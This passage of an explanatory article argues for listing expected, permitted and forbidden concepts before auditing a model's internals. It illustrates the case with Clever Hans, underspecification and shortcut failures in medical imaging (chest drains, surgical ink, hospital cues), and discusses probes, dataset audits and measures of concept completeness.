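# Writing down expected concepts in advance as a specification for model internals

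## What does it mean to specify a model's concepts in advance?

Developers or auditors specify a model's concepts in advance by listing which properties of the input the model should use for its task, which it may use and which it must not use. They write this list before anyone looks inside the trained model, then examine the model's internals against it. A concept here is any property that a person can name and that a model may represent internally, such as "irregular border" or "ruler in the picture". The list supplements the specification that developers usually write for a model's outputs, which states how often the answers must be right, on which cases, and how large an error they will tolerate.

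The case for such a list starts from a kind of failure that researchers have named after a horse.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission of thirteen people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none.

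In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the matter. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, Hans was correct 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

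Hans was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward to wait for the answer, and when Hans reached the right number of taps, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk without knowing it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement. Pfungst found that anyone who knew these signs could control the horse's answers by giving them on purpose.

A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gives right answers by using a cue that merely accompanies the answer in the data. This is also commonly called "shortcut learning", and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats Clever Hans behaviour as equivalent to relying on a shortcut. One of the best-known examples comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). They compared two image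 classifiers, an older design and a deep neural network, which both recognised horses very accurately on a standard test set. Heatmaps of the parts of each picture that mattered most highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

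Testing had not exposed the problem because the horse pictures in the test set carried the tag too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as the usual situation: developers split one dataset into training and test sets, the cue appears in both, and accuracy drops only on data from another source.

### What there is to examine inside a network

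A neural network turns its input into numbers, layer by layer. The numbers that a layer computes for one picture are the picture's activations at that layer. For example, a layer might turn a photograph of a mole into 512 numbers.

A component is a unit of the network that a researcher can examine on its own. The simplest is a neuron, which produces one of those numbers. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) looked through the 512 neurons in the next-to-last layer of a melanoma classifier. Neuron 403 responded to measurement scale bars, neuron 508 to blue band-aids and neuron 272 to reddened skin.

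Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for patterns across a whole layer. For example, they can average the activations for mole pictures with a ruler and subtract the average for pictures without one. The result, again 512 numbers, is a concept direction for "ruler". Activations further along it generally come from pictures in which the ruler is more evident.

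A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a layer's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A researcher might train one using a few hundred mole pictures labelled "ruler" or "no ruler" and then test it on new pictures. If it does well, the layer holds information about whether a picture contains a ruler.

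Unlike a probe, which can find only a concept that someone has labeled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network trained to break the activations into many features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the activations from those features. If one neuron responds to both rulers and body hair, for example, a sparse autoencoder may produce a separate feature for each. A person can then name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

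### Why a good test score leaves the question open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. They borrow the idea from algebra, where a system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions.

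One of their examples involves no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But under the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 4.5%. A procedure that checks only the fit to early data cannot distinguish between them, so its answer depends on where the search started.

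Models with similar test scores can also differ in how they relate concepts, such as gender and profession. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in their random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start off training). The versions judged how similar two sentences were and agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 in some versions to 0.7 in others. It had little to do with the test score, so choosing the most accurate version would not have meant choosing the one least tied to gender.

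Medical imaging shows a similar spread. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers in batches of fifty that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models in their main experiments were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their batch. The share of cases on which a batch did not fully agree ranged from 1.2% for one batch of blood-cell models to 50% for one batch of breast-ultrasound models. The 50% figure calls for caution because accuracy within a breast-ultrasound batch varied by as much as 16%, and the data were too few to tell whether such gaps were real. Disagreement about a patient also does not prove that two models use different concepts.

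*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on that last point. It studies models that first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them. Feng and colleagues trained several of these models at once, with a term in the training objective that pushed their concept predictions apart, and obtained accurate models with different rationales. In their illustration, one model could identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by the shape of its beak. This shows that such alternatives exist, but it is less clear how often ordinary training produces them. Feng and colleagues also argue that changing the random seed usually yields models with similar underlying representations, though the BERT result suggests that for some concepts a new seed is enough to make a difference.

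D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where an unwanted cue improves the test score. If doctors draw ink around the moles that worry them, the ink carries information that the rest of the picture may lack, and the best-scoring model has to use it. When training is underspecified, a concept list helps developers choose among models that score equally well, so enforcing it may not reduce accuracy at all. But if the cue is informative, developers who enforce the list should expect a lower score on the original test data, and they need to decide beforehand to accept it.

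In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire express the tie-breaker as a formula. They seek the model θ that minimises the task loss R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε. The function ω uses the model's internal representations to measure how badly the model breaks a rule about a concept, and ε is the largest violation the developer will tolerate. Many models minimise R, and the constraint selects among them.

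### Encoding, relying on and expressing a concept

The rule measured by ω can take more than one form, and mixing these forms up causes much confusion. Fel and colleagues use the example of a model that screens résumés.

The screener encodes gender if its activations hold information about the applicant's gender. It probably does, because first names, clubs and career breaks all correlate with gender. A successful probe shows only that the activations hold this information.

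A résumé screener relies on gender if its score changes when the applicant's gender is altered and everything else is held fixed. Clever Hans failed this kind of test when only his view of the questioner changed. A screener can encode gender in its activations and still pass if nothing between those activations and the score uses it. Fel and colleagues note that an outside reader can see that a résumé mentions gender but cannot tell from this whether the score depends on it.

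A hiring model expresses gender if the concept appears in its output, such as a written summary for the recruiter. Fel and colleagues also use the word for a concept's presence in activations, but here it refers only to outputs. The model may produce a summary that never mentions gender and a score that depends heavily on it. Relying on a concept without expressing it can also be desirable. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, but its reply should not express harmful content.

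So a concept list needs to specify which of the three it constrains. Banning the encoding of a concept is the most drastic constraint and often a mistake, since a model may need the concept to discount it. Most entries concern reliance.

### A sample list

The list below is an invented example for a classifier that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Several entries come from the features and artefacts that Dreyer and colleagues used in their audit.

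| Concept | The classifier's score... |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | should rely on it |
| Irregular border | should rely on it |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | should rely on it |
| Position on the body | may rely on it |
| Redness | may rely on it inside the lesion, must not in the surrounding skin |
| Ruler | may rely on it to measure the lesion; its mere presence must not matter |
| Band-aid | must not rely on it |
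| Body hair | must not rely on it |
| Ink marks on the skin | must not rely on it |

The first four entries are expected concepts and the last three are forbidden ones. Redness and the ruler are conditional. The ruler entry shows why encoding is the wrong target. A classifier that measures lesions has to recognise rulers, so detecting "ruler" in its activations with a probe is not a violation.

An unlisted concept is one that the model relies on but nobody put on the list. It might be the colour cast of one clinic's camera, or a real sign of disease that the dermatologists forgot. Finding one is a reason for a person to investigate, since it doesn't by itself show whether the model is flawed.

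A behavioural specification for the same classifier would instead describe how its outputs should behave. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit statements of expected behaviour, which they call contracts, together with stress tests that can prove them wrong. One contract might be that accuracy is equal across skin types. Another might be that the score doesn't change when a tester pastes a ruler into the picture. Checking the second contract already tests whether the classifier relies on rulers, without examining its internals.

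Behavioural tests and audits against a concept list overlap, but they differ in how they handle cues that nobody anticipated. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the deep network, which had correctly used the horse itself to recognise horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Nobody would think to write a stress test for padding. The researchers also missed it when they went through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps automatically. In an audit against a concept list, padding would count as unlisted and somebody would have to deal with it. The advantage of behavioural tests is that they measure the effect on the output directly and do not depend on anyone having read the internals correctly.

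### Why the list comes first

Among the horse pictures, the automatic grouping also found a cluster in which the older classifier responded to wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. Relying on this equipment could be a shortcut or a sensible use of context. Someone who already knows that the classifier uses hurdles, and wants to ship it, can easily argue for context. The main advantage of writing the list before looking is that the auditor cannot fit the standard to the findings.

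*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes fixing the library of concepts even earlier, before training begins. Separate training runs then produce different parameters, but the outputs of every resulting model must be explained using the same concepts.

The rule for doubtful cases also has to be set in advance, as the story of Hans shows. Pfungst had stated before his tests what each result would mean: if Hans could answer when nobody present knew the solution, von Osten was right and the inquiry would end. But von Osten at first agreed only to small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly, against 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight. By that count, Hans was right about half the time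 without seeing anyone, and he seemed not to need the questioner at all.

Modern audits can have a similar problem. Dreyer and colleagues drew up a list for the category "ox" in a general image classifier, with curved horns among the valid concepts and palm trees among the spurious ones. The audit found that the classifier used palm trees, but they had already come across the palm-tree neuron while exploring the same network, so the result is a good illustration of the method but a weaker test of the network. Their melanoma list is closer to an advance specification, because its spurious concepts came from artefacts that earlier studies had reported.

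## Would a list have caught the known failures in medical imaging?

A list would probably have caught some of the best-known failures in medical imaging, because a doctor could have named the misleading cue before anyone trained a model. In other cases a doctor could have named only the general problem, such as "the model recognises the hospital", but not the image details that identified the hospital. Most of the researchers who found these failures did not start from a written list, so judging what a doctor would have put on one involves some hindsight. The most convincing evidence is a warning that someone published before the failure was found.

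### Chest drains and surgical ink

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network might learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. Such a network could miss patients in an emergency department who need treatment, because they don't have a drain yet.

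Two years later, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) reported pneumothorax models that relied on drains. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, credits this discovery to subgroup analyses, in which researchers measure accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain. A gap between the groups suggests that a model relies on drains but doesn't prove it, because patients with a drain may also differ from the others in other ways. Researchers can run this test without looking inside the network, but someone has to record which X-rays show a drain.

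Testing the model at another hospital might not have helped, because doctors everywhere use drains, so the cue would accompany the disease there too. Zech and colleagues noted that a model with this kind of shortcut may generalise well and still be of little use in a clinic.

Surgical ink is an even clearer case. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma network already approved for sale in Europe. They compared its scores before and after someone marked the skin with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. The ink lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly calls harmless, from 84.1% to 45.8%, according to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026). False alarms therefore rose from about one in six harmless lesions to more than half. Since the ink was what changed, this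 is strong evidence that the network relied on it.

A dermatologist could easily have named ink in advance, because doctors draw the marks themselves. But knowing about a cue doesn't settle what to do about it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions the drop in specificity, yet its authors left pictures with surgical markings in their dataset. They argued that the ink would do less harm there because the dataset contained no benign lesions, though they conceded that doctors might outline the more suspicious lesions. If ink had been on a concept list, they would have had to make this argument before training and then check the model against it.

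### The hospital as a cue

Zech and colleagues' own experiments were on pneumonia. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

Accuracy here is measured by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on pictures from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new pictures from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The network therefore scored best when the test included comparisons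 between patients from different hospitals.

Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. If we draw one image of each kind, there is a 73% chance (0.91 × 0.80) that the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ignores what the images show and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Together, these pairs give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

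To test whether networks use this difference, they assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

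Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital each picture came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right. Delzer and Bender, in their reproducibility study, describe the pneumonia network as relying on hospital markers. But these heatmaps came from the network trained to identify hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network relied on the markers. The tokens were also only one of many clues to the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

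Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed only later, when they went through images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A technician could probably have told them this at the start.

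The problem was more extreme with COVID-19. In 2021, DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that many teams had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific publications, and all other X-rays from an NIH dataset. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore perfectly separated COVID-19 patients from everyone else. A network trained on such data had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same collections but 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, losing about half its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop.

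Anyone who knew how the teams had assembled their data could have put "which collection the image came from" on a list of forbidden concepts. Writing down how a network recognises the collection would have been much harder.

### Looking at many explanations

Several teams had already examined their COVID-19 models with such heatmaps, also called saliency maps. Each team published between one and three maps and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave and his co-authors looked at far more maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows that the publications had added, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders.

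The team then trained generative networks to redraw X-rays of COVID-19 patients to resemble those of other patients, and vice versa. The redrawn X-rays had clearer or hazier lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the text markers and the brightness of the borders changed too. Because the generative networks learned from the data, not the classifiers, these changes mainly show which cues the data contained. But the classifiers' predictions reliably changed for the redrawn X-rays, so the classifiers probably used many of the same cues.

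Swapping the markers between X-rays gave more direct evidence. In one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, a marker from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray raised the model's predicted probability of disease from about one in a million to about one half. The opposite swap lowered the COVID-19 patient's predicted probability, but only to a value still above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, and the team confirmed the result on a random sample of X-rays.

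To remove the markers, the team cropped every picture to its central 75% and retrained the network, but its accuracy at other hospitals did not improve. DeGrave thinks this is probably because the pictures contain many redundant cues, so a network that loses one can use another. The team also trained a network on better data, in which the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many pictures as one of their earlier ones, yet the AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The saliency maps still showed some attention to shortcuts.

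DeGrave describes checking saliency maps across a whole dataset as very laborious. Spectral relevance analysis reduces this work by grouping heatmaps automatically, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. Ideally, each group corresponds to one way of reaching the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding around aeroplanes this way. But Delzer and Bender found that the method struggles when the cue is complex or when very few pictures lack it, and both conditions are common in medicine.

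Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) also reported Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models. These models learn from data without labels for any particular task, and developers later adapt them to tasks such as diagnosis. This is a problem for a concept list because the model may have learned its shortcut before there was a task to write a list for.

DeGrave and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers. They used generative models to alter photographs so that a classifier's answer changed, and dermatologists judged what was different in these counterfactual images. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the classifiers used the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

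Pigment would have been on any dermatologist's list, and someone who knows cameras might have added colour balance. Skin texture is harder to classify as legitimate or spurious. DeGrave calls the use of background skin only "perhaps" spurious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* treats the lack of surrounding skin in its photographs as a limitation, because sun damage and other pigmented lesions were hard to assess without it. So the audit could find that a classifier relied on skin texture without settling whether it should.

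### Checks that leave the model closed

One of the simplest checks is to remove the part of the input that should show signs of the disease. DeGrave cites a study in which COVID-19 models stayed accurate when given only the borders of the X-rays. Researchers can do the same with voice recordings by deleting the speech. An earlier experiment used only the silences in recordings to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, and reached nearly 100% accuracy.

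In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tried this on five more collections of clinical recordings. They trained classifiers on the full recordings and on the silences alone, using three ways of turning sound into numbers. They compared the classifiers by weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, the classifiers trained on silence scored higher than those trained on full recordings in all three comparisons, with 0.90 against 0.82 in one of them.

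The other collections provide weaker evidence. For depression, classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.74 on silence and between 0.66 and 0.75 on full recordings. But 76% of the speakers were not depressed, so a classifier that labeled nobody as depressed would score about 0.66. In one of the two Parkinson's collections, classifiers did clearly worse on silence, scoring 0.46 to 0.59 compared with 0.74 to 0.87 on full recordings. Even the dysarthria result rests on only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. In a collection of people who stutter, Jouaiti and Ma used silence alone to identify where each recording was made, with a score of up to 0.89.

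The dysarthria classifier depended most on features related to loudness. Loudness varies with the position of the microphone, but the disorder also affects how loudly people speak. A speech therapist could have listed loudness in advance, but only as a conditional entry, like the ruler in the sample list for skin lesions.

Testing on data from elsewhere is another closed check. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart traces and discharge summaries. It found that the usual tests overestimated accuracy by 20% on average compared with tests on outside data, and it attributes the gap to hidden shortcuts. It also introduces a way to estimate outside accuracy without outside data, and the estimates came within 4% on average.

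In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) start even earlier, auditing the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Their tool, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The journal npj Digital Medicine has published the work, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded property of the pictures, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. The first is utility, which measures how much the property A reveals about the diagnosis Y:

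I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the property is known. The tool also corrects for agreement by chance. For the second score, detectability, the tool trains a network to guess the property from the image and measures how much information the guesses give about the true values. If both scores are high, a diagnostic model can find the property and use it to improve its diagnoses.

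Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs. These are some of the scores:

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Height of the image file | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Width of the image file | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

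The height and width scores are surprising because the software had resized every picture to the same dimensions before the network saw it. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that was about as informative as these properties and trained classifiers on the marked pictures. When they reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test pictures, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case and doesn't show that any particular classifier relies on image size.

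G-AUDIT can rank only the properties that somebody has recorded. ICT&Health gives the example of two skin clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly saw high-risk patients, and rulers regularly appeared in the photographs from one of the two. G-AUDIT could flag the rulers only if the dataset noted which pictures contained one. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the approach, reliably identified artefacts that were nearly invisible to people, but it too worked from known attributes. An expert still has to decide whether a high-scoring property is a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

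### Which cues could a clinician have named?

The table compares the cases. The judgements in the last two columns are partly matters of opinion.

| Case | Cue | How researchers found it | Could a clinician have named it beforehand? | Could a check have caught it without opening the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drain | Separate accuracy for patients with and without a drain | Yes; a published warning came first | Yes, once someone labels the drains |
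| Melanoma, Winkler and colleagues | Surgical ink | Scores before and after marking the skin | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia, Zech and colleagues | Hospital and department | Outside data, altered disease rates, heatmaps of a second network | The hospital, yes; the scanner differences, probably only a technician | Yes |
| COVID-19, DeGrave and co-authors | Markers, borders, patient position | Outside data, saliency maps, generated pictures, swapped markers | The mixed collections, yes; borders and shoulders, unlikely | Partly; some cues also occur in outside data |
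| Skin lesions, DeGrave and colleagues | Skin texture, colour balance | Generated pictures that dermatologists judged | Colour balance, perhaps; skin texture, unlikely | Yes, if a tester thinks of altering them |
| Dysarthria, Jouaiti and Ma | Recording conditions, possibly loudness | Classifiers trained on silence | Yes | Yes |
| Skin-lesion data, Drenkow and colleagues | Image size and year | Statistical audit of the dataset | Camera or clinic, yes; image size, unlikely | Yes, before training |

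Clinicians are best placed to foresee cues from medical care, such as drains, ink, rulers and portable scanners. They are less likely to know how an archive stores its pictures or how a research team combined two datasets, so a list written by clinicians alone would have missed some foreseeable cues. People who look for bias also tend to start with patient traits such as age and sex. Drenkow and colleagues point out that the closest earlier methods considered only such traits, while their own audits often ranked other properties higher. In two of three tasks on stigmatising language in medical notes, for instance, the clinical specialty revealed more than race or sex did.

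The wording of an entry also matters. "Must not rely on the metal marker" would have been too narrow for the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, which had many other ways to recognise the source. "Must not rely on which hospital took the picture" covers all of them, including those that nobody can list. As with the ruler, an auditor would have to test whether the model relies on this information, not whether it encodes it, for example by changing the disease rates as Zech and colleagues did.

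None of these discoveries began with a neuron or a learned feature, though saliency maps require access to the model's internals. Even the neuron-level melanoma audit by Dreyer and colleagues started from artefacts that were already known. These cases therefore give stronger support for writing down forbidden cues than for checking for them inside the model.

The strongest argument for checking a model's internals comes from cues that also appear in outside data and that a tester cannot easily edit. In both of DeGrave's COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease, and a network with the same design as the COVID-19 models could learn to predict sex accurately from the X-rays. DeGrave infers from this that the COVID-19 models probably used sex. Testing at another hospital would not expose the shortcut if the same pattern held there, and a patient's sex is harder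 to change in an X-ray than a marker is.

Some cues are hard to name even after researchers know they exist. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and can recognise race from X-rays. DeGrave describes a follow-up study in which researchers designed visual features of the retina by hand and tested which differed between the sexes. The features accounted for only part of the networks' accuracy, and it is unclear whether the networks use them at all. A list could still forbid reliance on sex, but the people writing it could not specify which visible detail of the retina to look for.

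## What belongs on the list, and can experts know it beforehand?

Experts can list many of the concepts a model should use, because they already teach them to students. They can also list many of the cues it should ignore, because earlier models wrongly relied on them. But they can't know the whole list beforehand. A model may find a real sign of disease that isn't in any textbook. And some forbidden concepts, such as a patient's race, affect so much of the image that nobody can simply remove them.

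### Where entries come from

Clinical guidelines are the obvious source of expected concepts. For melanoma, the best known is the ABCDE rule. A is for asymmetry between the two halves of a mole, B for an irregular border, C for a mixture of colours, D for a diameter of more than about 6 millimetres, and E for evolving, or changing over time.

In 1998, Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published the seven-point checklist for skin lesions seen through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. A doctor gives two points each for an atypical network of pigment, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular streaks, irregular patches of pigment, irregular dots and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. A total of three or more suggests melanoma. Unlike a plain list of concepts, the checklist also specifies how much each one counts.

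Turning a guideline into entries takes some judgement. When Dreyer and colleagues audited their melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule, they used "crusty surface" as a rough substitute for "evolving", because a single photograph can't show change. Guidelines also have gaps. The ABCDE rule can miss nodular melanomas, a fast-growing type, because they are often symmetrical and evenly coloured. And guidelines contain almost no forbidden concepts, because they are written for doctors, who already know that a ruler in the picture isn't a symptom.

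The unwanted concepts on the list come mainly from catalogues of artefacts that misled earlier models. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, list band-aids, rulers and vignetting (dark image corners). These catalogues are reliable for the artefacts they include, but they cover only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, usually in a few public datasets.

Laws against discrimination supply another group of entries, such as race, sex and disability. These laws name traits of people but don't specify which details of a picture reveal them. They also don't determine which traits are medically relevant. For example, a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer should take sex into account.

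A language model can draft a list in seconds. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) propose asking one for concepts commonly associated with a task, possibly with no human involved. They expect human concepts to be mostly free of misleading cues. That seems optimistic for this purpose, because texts about oxen also mention carts and ploughed fields. An expert would still have to sort the draft into expected and forbidden concepts. The language model also probably learned from the guidelines, so its draft isn't an independent check on them.

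Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also analyse how long a list should be, in a simplified setting where a model must answer from the listed concepts alone. A short list helps when training examples are scarce, but leaving out a useful concept does more harm as the number of examples grows. This trade-off doesn't apply to a list used only for an audit. Extra entries take up the experts' time but don't affect the model, so it makes sense to write a long list.

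### Measuring how much the list covers

Once a model exists, an auditor can estimate whether the listed concepts are enough to account for its answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness. They split the network into a first part, which computes the activations at some layer, and a second part h, which turns them into an answer. For each picture x they measure how strongly its activations point along each concept direction, which gives a short list of scores v(x). Then they train a small network g to rebuild the activations from these scores alone, feed the result into h and count the correct answers:

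η = (max over g of accuracy[h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (accuracy[f(x)] − a)

Here f is the original model and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

One of their tests used a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Their method automatically found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, this means the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 0.89. Two of the concepts covered negative phrases, and a third covered strong praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The most frequent words for the fourth were "movies", "like", "see" and "movie", so it is hard to say what that concept is. A set of concepts can therefore be nearly complete without being fully understandable.

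Recovering accuracy is a coarse test, because two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different patients. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) compare the outputs themselves in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They define completeness error as the smallest typical difference achievable between the model's outputs and outputs computed from the concepts. They also prove that if the activations can be rebuilt from the concepts with a typical error of r, and the rest of the network magnifies any change at most L times, then the completeness error is at most L × r. This limit may be too loose to be useful if L is large.

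A list can score low even when most of it is right. Yeh and colleagues give an example with m concepts, each present half the time and independently of the others. The model outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are present. If the list omits just one concept, the others predict the output no better than chance, so completeness is 0. The score can also be low because a concept direction is inaccurate or g is badly trained.

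A high score is even easier to misread. If most melanomas in the data have both an irregular border and a ruler beside them, the border may predict the answers of a model that relies on the ruler. Unequal category sizes can also inflate the score. Suppose a skin classifier with nine categories is 80% accurate on data in which 65% of the pictures show inflammatory conditions. Even with a list of useless concepts, g could be right 65% of the time by always answering "inflammatory". Random guessing among nine categories is right 11% of the time, so the list would score (65 − 11)/(80 − 11), or about 0.78.

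We can also test a list without any model, by working out how accurately anyone could diagnose from it. *DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) used 3,230 skin photographs in which dermatologists had marked the presence or absence of 48 concepts. The photographs had only 813 different descriptions, and 11.1% of them shared the same one, a raised patch with redness. A method that uses only the description must give the same answer for every photograph that shares it, so at best it can pick the most common disease among them. This limits accuracy to 38.9% for 113 diseases. For nine broad categories the limit is 77.6%, compared with 65.1% for always answering "inflammatory".

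This result is sobering for a vocabulary that dermatologists use in practice, but the yes-or-no format is part of the problem. The annotators marked about three concepts per photograph and did not record their degree or arrangement. An entry such as "irregular border" on an audit list can cover much more detail than a yes-or-no mark.

Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, compared the same 48 concepts with features that a large general-purpose image network extracted from the pictures. Using 20,411 records pooled from four datasets, they predicted the nine categories with an AUC of 0.856 from the concepts and 0.891 from the network's features. They could drop up to 18 concepts without a significant loss of AUC, because other concepts made up for the missing ones. So some concepts on the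 list were redundant, and the list was apparently incomplete. The network's small advantage could come from valid signs that aren't on the list, from shortcuts, or both.

### Valid concepts that nobody listed

If some of that advantage comes from valid signs, a strict list would make medicine worse by excluding them. In a few cases, a computer did find something that experts had overlooked.

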